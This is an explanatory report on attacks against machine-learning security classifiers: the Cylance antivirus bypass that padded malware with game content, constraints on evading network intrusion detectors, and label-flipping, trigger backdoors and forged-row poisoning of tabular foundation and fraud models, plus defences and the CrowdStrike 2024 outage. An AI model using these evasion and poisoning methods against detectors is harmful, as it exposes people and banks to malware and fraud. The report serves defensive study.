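CylancePROTECT checks a program file before it runs. It extracts features such as the file's size, structure and contents, and a neural network combines them into a score from −1,000 (malicious) to 1,000 (harmless). Cylance advertised that its model could recognise malware that nobody had written yet, and the company had some evidence for this. Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) describes a test commissioned by Cylance in which a 2015 version caught malicious programs that first appeared in 2016 and 2018.

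The intrusion detectors that Zaro tested resisted altered attacks but missed many new ones. Cylance's model seems to have had the opposite problem.

Many of the model's features came from parts of a file that anyone can add to without changing what the program does. To prevent false alarms, Cylance had also given special treatment to certain trusted programs, including a popular online game. Adi Ashkenazy, Skylight's chief executive, told Vice that he could see why Cylance did this, but he thought the real problem was that features of trusted software carried enough weight in the scoring to override everything else. The model rated a malicious file as harmless if it also contained enough material from the game, even though the malicious code was still there. Cylance's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, conceded that the model might have "overestimated the goodness" of such features.

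Suppose, as a simplification, that a model scores a file by adding up its evidence. A file gets −700 for code that encrypts the user's documents, −200 for trying to hide and +1,400 for resembling the game, for a total of +500. The resemblance can offset the encryption in the sum, even though it doesn't make the encryption any less harmful. Cylance's network was more complicated, but the result was similar. The score of WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted hospitals in 2017, rose from −1,000 to 545.

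*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) calls this a rediscovery of the "good word" attack on spam filters, in which spammers pad a message with words that are common in legitimate mail. A designer can prevent this attack by building a model in which added content never makes a file look less suspicious. But such a model can't use signs that a file is harmless, so it may raise more of the false alarms that Cylance was trying to avoid.

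### How often the bypass worked

Published success rates for the bypass range from 50% to 100%. The main sources are Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) and *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a note from the CERT Coordination Center, a US body that publishes warnings about software flaws.

| Source of the figure | Files tested | Share accepted as harmless |
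|---|---|---|
| Skylight Cyber | The top 10 malware programs of May 2019 | 100% |
| Skylight Cyber | 384 malicious files from online collections | Close to 90% |
| Vice, on Skylight's test | The same 384 files | About 84% |
| CERT Coordination Center | Malicious files in the reported test | About 85% |
| Cylance, as CERT reports it | Internal test, files not described | 50% |

Skylight Cyber got its best result, 88.54% or 340 of the 384 files, after strengthening the change, which probably explains the slightly lower figures from Vice and the CERT Coordination Center. Cylance's 50% is harder to interpret because the note omits which files the company used and how it altered them. The gap matters less than it seems, because an attacker who owns a copy of the product can check each file before using it, and even a 50% success rate leaves plenty of working malware. CERT likewise concluded that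 the effort would be low at either rate, even for unsophisticated attackers.

The researchers also ran altered files on a virtual computer with CylancePROTECT switched on, and the product didn't stop the files. This test is relevant to Cylance's defence that the bypass got past only one of the product's components. However, Integris IT, a reseller, reports that Cylance advised customers to set two other components, memory protection and script control, to block threats. The published accounts don't make clear whether the researchers had used those settings.

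### The fix and the dispute over disclosure

BlackBerry Cylance (2019) replied three days after Skylight's post. It confirmed the problem but denied that it was a "universal bypass", and announced three changes. The parser, which reads a file and extracts its features, would check for tampering. The model would detect when certain features carried too much weight. Cylance also removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It had already corrected the scoring in its cloud service and promised an update for customers' computers within days.

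Ashkenazy doubted that a real fix could come so quickly. In *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, he told SearchSecurity that Cylance could soon block the known trick, but that removing the bias would mean choosing new features, then retraining and revalidating the model. Removing the bias towards games could also bring back the false alarms it was there to prevent. Cylance's two posts on the fix give no false-positive rate, so they don't show whether this happened.

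The second post reports that SE Labs, a testing company, altered common malware using Skylight's technique and some others. According to BlackBerry Cylance, the updated model caught every variation. But the post does not give the number of samples, and Cylance both requested the test and announced the result. On 7 September 2019, Skylight Cyber wrote that the bypass still worked on the home edition and that it had been unable to check the business edition.

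The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published trick and make similar ones harder to find, but it thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It inferred this from neural networks for images, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files makes tampering harder. It advised customers to add other layers of protection, and developers to keep signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

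Skylight had published without first warning Cylance, although Ashkenazy had spoken to Vice. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, called this "completely irresponsible". Ashkenazy told Integris IT that he saw the discovery as a "passive bypass" rather than a software vulnerability, and that Skylight had protected customers by withholding the details needed to use the bypass.

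The first argument has some merit, since a programmer can't correct a learned bias the way they would a faulty line of code, but customers were exposed either way. The second argument became much weaker in September, when Skylight released the withheld material on the same day it described the home edition as still vulnerable.

### From a feature vector to a working program

Most research on evasion changes the numbers that a model receives, whereas Skylight changed files. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out how the two are related. Write *z* for a real object, such as a program, and *φ* for the software that turns it into features, so that

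*φ*(*z*) = *x*

An attack on the features finds a change *δ* for which the model accepts *x* + *δ*. The attacker also needs a program with those features, and usually cannot invert *φ* to get one. Many programs may share the same features, or no working program may have them.

Pierazzi and colleagues list four requirements for a realistic attack. The attacker must be able to make the change, the altered object must still serve its purpose, it must look plausible to a person inspecting it, and the change must survive any preprocessing. FraudBench's rules for loan records cover part of this, but some requirements can't be written as rules about features.

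Meeting these requirements usually alters more than the attacker intended. If *T* is the change to the object, its new features are

*φ*(*T*(*z*)) = *x* + *δ* + *η*

where *η* stands for the side-effect features. For example, a programmer who adds one function may also have to add the libraries that it needs, and the model sees those as well. The side effects can help or hurt the attacker, who often can't calculate them in advance.

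Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if some attack on the features succeeds while obeying the constraints on those features. The reverse doesn't hold, because it may be impossible to build a real object with the altered features. A successful attack on the features is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the system is vulnerable in practice.

In the Cylance bypass, the researchers did not have to run *φ* backwards, because they changed files directly and watched the score. They only added material, so the malware still worked, and the parser did not discard the addition. Plausibility was the weakest point, since an analyst might wonder why ransomware contained parts of a game, but antivirus software classifies most files without anyone looking at them. Cylance's new check for tampering was a form of preprocessing that future attacks would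 have to get past.

Realistic attacks can also be automated. Using a dataset of 170,000 Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues added working parts of harmless apps to malicious ones. The altered apps evaded both a well-known malware classifier and a version that other researchers had hardened against evasion. Each app took only minutes to produce on average. However, Pierazzi and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew everything about the model.

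### What altered network traffic has to satisfy

Each of the four requirements has an equivalent for network traffic.

| Requirement | Altered program | Altered network traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Available changes | The attacker can make the change, often by adding material | The attacker can change what his own machine sends, and when |
| Preserved function | The malware still works | The traffic follows the protocol and the attack still succeeds |
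| Plausibility | The program looks ordinary to an analyst | Timing and volume don't stand out |
| Surviving preprocessing | The change remains after software removes unused code | The change remains after a sensor captures the packets and computes the features |

*Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) explains why these requirements are hard to meet. Time, bytes and packet counts depend on one another, and a random change to a protocol field can break the connection. Zaro therefore allowed changes to only 42 of 82 features, excluding the server's replies and the TCP flags.

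Suppose an attacker sends ten packets totalling 5,000 bytes in a flow, an average of 500 bytes per packet. An attack on the features might raise the average to 600 and leave the total at 5,000, which is impossible for ten packets. A real attacker would have to send 1,000 more bytes. The flow's rate in bytes per second would then rise by a fifth unless the flow also lasted longer, and the server might respond differently.

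*Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (Grini, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) measured how often standard research attacks break such rules. Up to 80.3% of the altered records were invalid, depending on the attack. For most attacks, removing the invalid records reduced the measured harm to the detector by 52% to almost 100%.

These figures come from NSL-KDD, an old dataset, and the published filter mainly checks that the protocol, service and connection flags are compatible. A record could pass without matching any real traffic. As in FraudBench, filtering gives little evidence about what a careful attacker could do. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026), which also requires altered flows to follow a set of rules, acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee an attacker could produce them.

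Preprocessing can also weaken an attack. In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), an attack that changed only the gaps between packets became less effective once the researchers saved the traffic to a file and read it back. Still, realistic evasion attacks on network detectors sometimes work. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) argues that success rates measured on features are systematically too high, but cites an attack that altered packets as they left the attacker's machine and evaded most of the classifiers tested at least 64.2% of the time.

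### Do real attackers need any of this?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that actual attackers use much simpler tactics than the ones researchers study. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. (The database now includes the Cylance bypass, but that was the work of researchers, not criminals.)

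Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a working phishing detector that had been unsure about some 9,000 samples in July 2022. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. They found tricks that had been known for decades among a small number of the others. The first- and third-place teams in a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector relied only on their knowledge of the field.

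This evidence probably misses some of the most important attacks. Evasions that go unnoticed aren't reported, and a sample of pages that the detector classified with low confidence excludes any that it accepted with high confidence. Apruzzese and colleagues write that they can't yet prove their claim.

The Cylance case supports the view that evading a classifier can take little effort. Ashkenazy said the analysis, the bypass and the blog post took about a week in total, and the published accounts describe researchers following a hunch about trusted software rather than calculating gradients. But the case is weak evidence of what criminals do. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* lists it among flaws that outsiders reported to a vendor and that attackers may never have used.

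The researchers also gained inside knowledge by taking apart a copy of the product. Critics of research attacks often call such knowledge unrealistic, as *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) does for intrusion detection, where outsiders can't normally see or query the model. But antivirus companies sell to home users, so anyone can study the product. For this reason, *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, despite its title, considers a more robust model one of the few workable defences in Cylance's case. The argument is weaker for a bank's fraud model, because a thief can't buy a copy.

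Tests that use gradients can still reveal weaknesses that attackers could exploit without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could search at random instead, as Square Attack does, so a gradient can be a faster way to find the same weaknesses. But many gradient-based tests limit how much each feature may change, and Skylight had no reason to keep its change small. A supplier that tested only small, precise changes could easily have missed this bypass, so it should also test large, crude ones.

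## Poisoned data and tabular foundation models

Poisoning changes the examples a model bases its predictions on, whereas the researchers who bypassed Cylance changed the files that a finished model was classifying. In most fraud and intrusion detectors, a false example has no effect until the owner retrains the model. Tabular foundation models don't have this delay because they use labelled examples as input for every prediction.

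### How a tabular foundation model predicts

TabPFN and TabICL are two widely studied models of this kind. Their developers train them in advance, mostly on a large number of artificial tables generated from random cause-and-effect rules. As Alparslan (2026) explains in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, the user then supplies labelled rows, called the context, and a new row. The model predicts the new row's label in a single pass, without changing its weights. A bank could supply 2,000 past payments marked "fraud" or "genuine" along with the €240 headphones order, and get a probability without training a model.

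TabPFN-3.5, the version that Alparslan tested, in effect holds a vote. It gives each context row *j* a weight *aⱼ* that depends on how relevant the row seems to the new one. The weights sum to 1, and

*P*(fraud) = Σ *aⱼ*, summed over the rows labelled fraud

If the rows labelled fraud have 70% of the weight, the order gets a fraud probability of 70%. TabICL instead turns the new row into a list of numbers that depends on the context, and a small neural network classifies that list.

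If a bank retrains its boosted trees every Sunday, a fraud that investigators confirm on Monday affects no decisions for six days. If the bank instead adds the case to a foundation model's context, it can affect the decision on the next payment. This is attractive because fraud changes quickly and its labels already arrive late. But a false label also takes effect at once, and the bank loses the days in which it could have checked the data. Alparslan calls a context "live" if the model reads it from a table that people are still writing to. A "frozen" context, which is fixed in advance, is about as exposed to poisoning as an ordinary training set.

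### How false examples could get in

Many of a bank's labels depend on what customers do. If the bank labels a payment genuine after a month without a dispute, a thief could make unusual purchases with his own card, wait out the month, and then make similar purchases with a stolen card. A customer could also make an honest shop look fraudulent by falsely disputing payments to it. Similarly, when security teams share threat data, an attacker who takes over one team's account could label malicious traffic as harmless, and the other teams might import that label.

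These routes are inferences from how organisations collect labels, and the experiments below did not test them. Alparslan assumes an attacker who can write directly to the table that supplies the context. He thinks the attack is easiest for someone who records case outcomes and also submits their own application.

The effect of false rows depends largely on how the software chooses the context. If it draws 2,000 rows at random from a million, ten false rows will put an average of 0.02 rows into the context. However, some systems look up the past rows most similar to the new one, so a false row that exactly copies the new one would be among the first chosen.

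### Ten rows out of 2,000

In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost on CIC-IDS2017 and on N-BaIoT, a dataset of harmless and botnet traffic from connected devices. Each run used 2,000 labelled rows, half of them attacks, and 1,000 test rows. The researchers removed exact duplicates, which made up 41% of N-BaIoT, and any feature that alone could classify more than 97% of rows correctly. The models still classified about 99% of the test rows correctly.

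The attacker could influence the context but not the model, and had three methods:

- **Label flipping.** The attacker relabels some malicious rows as benign.
- **Backdoor.** A backdoor is a hidden link between a pattern, called the trigger, and a label. The attacker puts the trigger into a few context rows, labels them benign, and later adds the same trigger to a real attack.
- **Selection.** The attacker can only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows enter the context, and favours those that most resemble the opposite class.

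The table gives averages over five runs. The backdoor figures are the share of triggered attacks that the model classified as benign, and the figures for the other two methods are accuracy on ordinary test rows.

| Method and dataset | Share of rows used | TabPFN-2.5 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, CIC-IDS2017: attacks accepted | 0.5% | 95.9% | 99.7% |
| Backdoor, N-BaIoT: attacks accepted | 0.5% | 100% | 99.7% |
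| Label flipping, CIC-IDS2017: accuracy | 20% | 98.9% | 88.2% |
| Label flipping, N-BaIoT: accuracy | 20% | 99.6% | 86.9% |
| Selection, CIC-IDS2017: accuracy | 20% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Selection, N-BaIoT: accuracy | 20% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The backdoor needed only ten poisoned rows, and with 40 it worked every time on CIC-IDS2017. Accuracy on ordinary traffic stayed above 99.8% even when a fifth of the context carried the trigger, so monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal the backdoor.

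The backdoor never worked on XGBoost, but Nassiri and colleagues had trained XGBoost on clean rows, so it could not have learned the trigger. The comparison suggests that the attack works through the context, but it is not evidence that boosted trees resist poisoning.

The trigger was also crude. In its main form, it set the chosen features to ten standard deviations above their average, which a simple range check might catch. The researchers tried subtler triggers but don't report separate success rates for them. They also don't report how often the trigger made TabPFN and TabICL misclassify inputs when the context was clean. Values that extreme could cause errors without any poisoning, although they didn't with XGBoost. Both datasets are easy to classify, and far less than half of real traffic is malicious.

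### One forged copy

In Alparslan's attack, which needs no trigger, the attacker knows which row they want the model to misclassify and replaces a random context row with an exact copy of that row, but with the wrong label. Across 30 public datasets, one such copy reversed 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's. Three copies reversed 94% and 97%, respectively. Copies with the right label reversed almost none, so the false label caused the reversals, not the duplication. Predictions for other rows barely changed.

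When an attack on TabPFN succeeded, the single forged copy held 31% of the weight in the model's vote on average, which wasn't usually enough to win alone. The copy also increased the model's attention to genuine rows of the wrong class, whose share rose from 11% to 45%. Together, the copy and these rows held about three-quarters of the vote.

The datasets included the public card data, where one copy reversed 55% of TabICL's correct predictions and 63% of TabPFN's, and three copies reversed all of them. Only five of the 30 targeted payments were frauds, so the result mostly shows that an attacker can make a genuine payment look fraudulent. It is little evidence that an attacker can make a fraud look genuine. The effect also varied a lot between datasets. On five of the 30, one copy reversed fewer than 10% of TabICL's correct predictions.

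Ordinary models were vulnerable too. When Alparslan trained them on the same poisoned rows, one copy reversed 98.7% of a random forest's correct predictions and 52% of those of CatBoost, a boosted-tree model. The figure for logistic regression was only 1.8%, but it was also the least accurate model to begin with. The main difference with a foundation model is timing, because with a live context an attacker can insert a row, get the decision he wants and then delete the row.

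### Backdoors in trained models

In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023), Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues planted backdoors in training data, including a large set of loans. One version of the trigger set three features to their most common values, so each value looked normal and only the combination was rare. In most cases, poisoning up to 3% of the rows was enough to make the trigger work nearly every time, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. Their attacks also worked on XGBoost.

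In another version, Pleiter and colleagues altered only rows that already belonged to the class the attacker wanted, and left the labels correct. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time in most experiments, although on the loan data it needed about twice as many poisoned rows. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the thief who shops with his own card. His purchases are genuine, but they could teach the model that some odd feature is a sign of a genuine payment. The selection attack of Nassiri and colleagues may have failed because that attacker had correct labels but couldn't add a trigger. However, the trigger value that Pleiter and colleagues used here was outside the feature's normal range, so a bank could spot it more easily.

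*CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) presents a later attack that uses gradients to find a trigger that works across both numerical and categorical features. The researchers computed the trigger on a neural network and used it to poison XGBoost's training data. With 2% of rows poisoned, XGBoost assigned 97% to 100% of triggered rows to the attacker's chosen class on five datasets. The attack worked about as well on Google's automated training service, which gave no warning about the data.

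One of the five datasets is the public card data. When the attacker's chosen class was "legitimate", the success rate was about 99.9%. But 99.8% of the payments are legitimate, so if the test included them, a model with no backdoor would have scored almost as high. The result for "fraud", 99.97% for XGBoost, is more informative. An attacker would use that version to get legitimate payments blocked.

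Poisoning 2% of a large training set is hard for an outsider, who would have to poison 3,700 of Worldline's 185,000 payments every day. A dishonest data supplier or employee could do it far more easily. The contexts of foundation models are much smaller, so a similar percentage may be only a few rows.

### Attacks on the new row

Foundation models are also open to evasion. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) kept the context clean and changed only the row to be classified, using the Constrained Adaptive Attack from TabularBench. They assumed the attacker had full access to the model and its context. They also tested a defence that changes the context but not the model's weights. It repeatedly attacks some of the context rows and puts the altered versions back with their correct labels. The table shows the share of bad loans or phishing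 addresses that each model recognised.

| Dataset and model | No attack | Attacked | Attacked, with the altered context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club, TabPFN | 59.7% | 9.0% | 41.2% |
| Lending Club, TabICL | 59.6% | 10.2% | 39.6% |
| Lending Club, XGBoost | 67.9% | 10.3% | – |
| Phishing, TabPFN | 97.1% | 25.2% | 69.4% |
| Phishing, TabICL | 96.7% | 20.2% | 75.6% |
| Phishing, XGBoost | 97.4% | 16.3% | – |

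Without the defence, the foundation models were about as fragile as XGBoost. Altering the context helped much more than adversarially training the model's weights, which left TabPFN at only 12.0% on Lending Club. But the benefit depended on preparing the context with the same strong attack used in the test. When the context was prepared with a weaker attack that takes less compute, TabPFN reached 14.7%. Even with the stronger attack, both foundation models stayed well below the roughly 70% that TabTransformer reached after adversarial training.

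Djilani and colleagues didn't test the defence against poisoning. It fills the context with rows that no customer produced, which could make it harder to spot rows that an attacker has planted.

Keeping a model's context secret offers some protection. When an attacker altered loan records, TabPFN recognised 9.2% of bad loans if the attacker had its exact context, and 32.6% if the attacker had only a different sample of loans from the same source. But an attacker can also use a foundation model as a stand-in for a model they can't see. Records designed to fool TabPFN cut XGBoost's recognition of bad loans from 67.9% to 32.7%.

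Nassiri and colleagues also tested evasion, comparing their attack with random noise of the same size. On CIC-IDS2017, at the largest perturbation allowed, noise evaded TabICL almost as often as the attack did, so a high evasion rate there mainly shows that the model is sensitive to any change. The attack could alter every feature and ignored network protocols, so the results don't show what an attacker could do with real traffic.

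### Payment companies' own models

Payment companies have started to train foundation models on their own transactions. Stripe, a large payment processor, announced one in May 2025 and said it had used tens of billions of transactions. The company claimed that its detection of card testing, in which criminals try out stolen card numbers, rose from 59% to 97% for large merchants. The announcement included no results on poisoned labels or altered payments.

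Stripe described the model as turning each payment into a list of numbers, which a separate classifier uses to look for attacks. If so, false labels would do harm when Stripe trains the classifier, and the experiments on trained models are a better guide to its weaknesses than the attacks on TabPFN's context.

### Defences and the evidence for them

The first defence is to control who can add or change labels, and to record where each label came from. Alparslan argues that write access to a live context amounts to access to the model's predictions. He also recommends saving the context behind each prediction, since an attacker can delete a false row afterwards. These arguments are sensible, but he didn't test them. Records of origin can't show that an undisputed purchase was part of a plan, but if a bank came to suspect a purchase, they would help it find every other row from the same card.

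He tested a simple check that searches the context for exact copies of the new row before each prediction. It found every poisoned row and raised a false alarm for 2% of ordinary rows. That would be far too many alarms for investigators to follow up by phone, but software could remove the copies and predict again. A thief could avoid the check by changing the amount by a cent.

A second defence limits how many rows one source can contribute. None of these studies tested it, but their results suggest that the limit would have to be very low. A cap of 0.5% allows ten rows in a context of 2,000, which is enough for the backdoor. Even a cap of one row per source would allow the single forged copy, and an attacker with several accounts could add more. A cap would still make attacks on large training sets harder.

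A bank could also keep a trusted reference set of payments whose labels investigators have confirmed. Alparslan's data provide a little indirect evidence that this would help. In 17 cases, the context already held a genuine duplicate of the target row with the correct label, and a single forged copy did not reverse any of those predictions. But few payments have an exact duplicate. To detect a targeted attack, the bank could score each payment with and without the newest rows and investigate large differences, although real changes in fraud would cause some of these too. This would be more useful than only measuring accuracy on the reference set, which wouldn't reveal a targeted attack because the predictions for other payments hardly change.

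Software that looks for suspicious training rows has a mixed record. Pleiter and colleagues had the most success with Spectral Signatures, which looks for unusual patterns in a neural network's internal values. An attacker who knew about it could usually evade it by choosing trigger values common in the target class. Tajalli and colleagues tried an Isolation Forest on census data with 520 poisoned rows, and the 520 rows it flagged were all clean.

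If prevention fails, the owner can roll back to an earlier version of the data. This is quick with a foundation model, because removing the false rows keeps them out of the next prediction. A trained model must be restored to an older version or retrained on clean data. Retraining alone may not be enough. Tajalli and colleagues simulated drift on two datasets and retrained two neural networks, apparently without removing the poisoned rows. The trigger's success rate fell to 19% and 24% for one network but stayed at 99% and 92% for the other. Rollback requires dated copies of the data and a good idea of when the poisoning began, and it can't recover a transfer that the bank has already approved.

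## The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The CrowdStrike outage was a software failure in a security product, not a misclassification. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, a US security company, sent a configuration file to Windows computers running Falcon, its product for detecting and blocking attacks. The file triggered a bug in Falcon that crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then millions of computers had crashed, and many could not restart.

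The case is relevant to classifiers because Falcon's machine learning models and its detection rules both reach computers as updates to the same highly privileged program. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the models come with new versions of this program, called the sensor. CrowdStrike tries a new version on its own machines first, then on those of early adopters, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. The July file was sent by a faster route meant for rules that engineers write to match suspicious behaviour. These rules went out without a staged release, and customers had less control over them. A faulty model would have had to pass more checks than this file did.

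### The missing value

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that had been on customers' computers for almost five months. In February, a new version of the sensor added a "template type" for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. A template type is a set of fields that engineers fill in to make a rule, and the sensor compares those fields with data from the computer.

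This form had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The tests, including all 12 automated cases, didn't reveal the mismatch because the last field always held a wildcard, which accepts anything, so the sensor never had to look up the 21st value. CrowdStrike released four rules in March and April that worked normally on customers' computers, and this was one reason it trusted the July update.

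On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which had a specific criterion in the last field. Before release, a program called the Content Validator passed both rules because it relied on the form's definition, which listed 21 fields, although the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The next time Windows notified the sensor of activity on a named pipe, the sensor looked for the 21st value in the list of 20. It read whatever came next in memory and treated that as the address of the missing value. The code checked that the address wasn't zero, but not that the list had a 21st entry.

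When an ordinary program makes such an error, Windows can close it and keep running. But Falcon's driver runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer.

This is CrowdStrike's own account. The crash record it published fits its explanation of the memory error, but outsiders can't easily check what the company wrote about its testing. In TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, Dustin Childs of Trend Micro, a competitor, praised CrowdStrike's response but doubted that the company was being fully transparent.

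### Damage and recovery

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. The damage was disproportionate because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026) lists airlines, banks, hospitals and 911 emergency lines among those disrupted, and CIO Dive adds stock markets and government agencies.

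ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* puts the estimated cost to companies at $5.4 billion. CIO Dive attributes more than $5 billion to Fortune 500 companies alone, so the estimate may leave out smaller firms and most of the world. Delta Air Lines, which was hit especially hard, claims it lost about $500 million.

Withdrawing the file protected only the computers that had not yet received it. The sensor saves such files to disk and loads its driver early during startup, so an affected computer could crash again before it downloaded a correction. Technicians therefore had to repair many machines by hand. Delta reset 40,000 servers this way, according to ITPro. Most companies recovered fully within days, but some took weeks.

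CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of Windows sensors online was more than 97% of its pre-update level by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. These figures cover all of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors, including those on machines that never crashed, although ITPro gives the 97% as the share of affected devices that were working again. If half the machines had crashed, for example, 97% online would mean that 94% of the crashed machines were back. The 99% is close to normal, since the number online usually varies by about 1% from week to week.

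### Speed against testing

Security companies have a good reason to release rules quickly. If criminals start using a new technique on Monday, a rule that arrives on Thursday leaves customers exposed for three days. heise online's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster* points out that customers who delay updates also wait longer for their sensors to recognise the newest attacks. *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage*, from the security non-profit CIS, similarly warns that a sensor with paused updates keeps working but becomes less effective over time.

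This argument is weaker for the July file. CrowdStrike meant it to collect data on possible new techniques, so a delay of a few hours would probably have done little harm. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the same computers and waited two hours, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, and the other 99% would have received the new rules two hours later. Two hours would probably have been long enough, since CrowdStrike took only 78 minutes to withdraw the file.

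More time would not have helped without better tests, because the bug had already gone unnoticed through months of normal use. One test with a specific criterion in the last field could have exposed it. The Stack's *Fuzzing and staggering CrowdStrike post-mortem suggests testing lessons learned the hard way* criticises CrowdStrike for relying on the validator instead of testing how updates behaved on actual computers. Software can run such a test in far less time than an engineer needs to write a rule, so CrowdStrike could have made its updates much safer with little delay.

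Shareholders accused CrowdStrike of putting "speed over everything else" and, citing former employees, of having no test plans or quality assurance team. A US judge dismissed their lawsuit in January 2026. He ruled that they had not plausibly shown an intent to defraud, which does not establish that CrowdStrike tested its updates well enough. Reuters reports that another judge has let Delta pursue most of its case against the company.

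### What CrowdStrike changed

The root cause analysis lists six faults, with at least one remedy for each.

| Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Nobody checked the number of fields against the sensor's code when building the sensor | The build software checks this automatically |
| The sensor could read past the end of the list | A bounds check stops it, and the code now supplies all 21 values |
| Tests used only a wildcard in the last field | Automated tests use specific criteria in every field |
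| The validator relied on the form's definition | The validator accepts only a wildcard in that field, with a more general check to follow |
| CrowdStrike did not test each new rule inside the sensor | Every new rule goes through additional tests before release |
| Rules went out without a staged release | CrowdStrike releases them in stages, and customers can choose where and when to install them |

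The bounds check alone would have prevented this crash, but staged release may be the more important change because it limits the damage from bugs nobody has anticipated. CrowdStrike first sends a new rule to a small "canary" group, then to successively larger groups called rings. At each stage, it waits and watches for crashes, slow computers and sudden increases in false alarms, and rolls the rule back if it finds a problem.

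CrowdStrike also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code and began an independent review of its quality process from development to release. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* describes a newer feature that detects repeated crashes and switches the computer to safe mode. This matters because rollback can't help a computer that always crashes before receiving it. Euronews (2025) reports that customers can now set different schedules for test systems and critical ones, or keep a specific version of the detection content. A bank could send each update to a few office laptops first and its payment servers later, although the servers would then also get new protection later.

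### Microsoft and the kernel

Under *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), Microsoft requires security companies in its partner programme to release updates in stages and monitor the effects. The initiative also introduces quick machine recovery, which lets Microsoft send a repair to computers that can't start normally. In a similar outage, this could spare technicians much of the manual work they had to do in 2024.

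A more ambitious change is to let security products work outside the kernel, in user mode, where ordinary programs run. A failure there is less likely to crash Windows. But the security experts CIO Dive interviewed described several disadvantages. A kernel driver can stop a malicious program before it does anything, while software in user mode has traditionally been notified only after the program started. User mode is also slower, and malware running at the same level of privilege has a better chance of disabling the security product.

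Microsoft's *What's next* announced in November 2026 that a platform for such products was generally available on Windows 11. Windows notifies the security product of events such as a program starting or a file changing, and the product can block them. The platform may solve part of the timing problem, but most products don't use it yet. CrowdStrike plans to support it in Falcon in early 2027 and describes it as a way to "augment" its protection in the kernel, so Falcon will probably keep a kernel driver for now.

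ilSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* notes that Microsoft has not banned kernel drivers and that a product outside the kernel can still freeze or apply the wrong rules. If a faulty rule made Falcon block a bank's payment software, the bank's payments would stop even though Windows kept running.

### Dependence on one vendor

An organisation that installs the same security product on every computer can lose all of them to one bad update, including the backups it needs for recovery. Using two vendors helps only if the computers protected by each can run the whole service alone. If a bank's database runs one vendor's product and its payment software runs the other's, a failure by either vendor stops payments, so the bank is worse off than with one vendor. A second vendor also costs money and gives security staff another system to learn.

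Euronews quotes a call for Europe to use technology based in Europe instead of foreign products. This would address concerns about foreign control, but a European vendor could make the same mistake as CrowdStrike. Microsoft's platform could create a new shared dependence. If many security products rely on the same Windows component, a bug in it could affect them all at once, however carefully each vendor tests its own updates.

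### Releasing a fraud model to every payment at once

A bank that applies a new fraud model or threshold to every payment at once takes a similar risk. Suppose it handles a million payments a day and a mistake in the new threshold makes it decline 3% of honest payments instead of 0.3%. That adds about 1,100 false declines an hour. If the bank tried the threshold on 1% of payments first, the mistake would add about 11 an hour, and the jump in the decline rate would still be visible by the end of the day.

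A fraud model could also have a similar bug. A model trained on 21 features might receive only 20 from the live payment system. If the test data contained a default value in the last column, the test could miss the problem, as CrowdStrike's tests did. But instead of crashing, the software could fill the gap with a zero and keep producing wrong scores that look normal.

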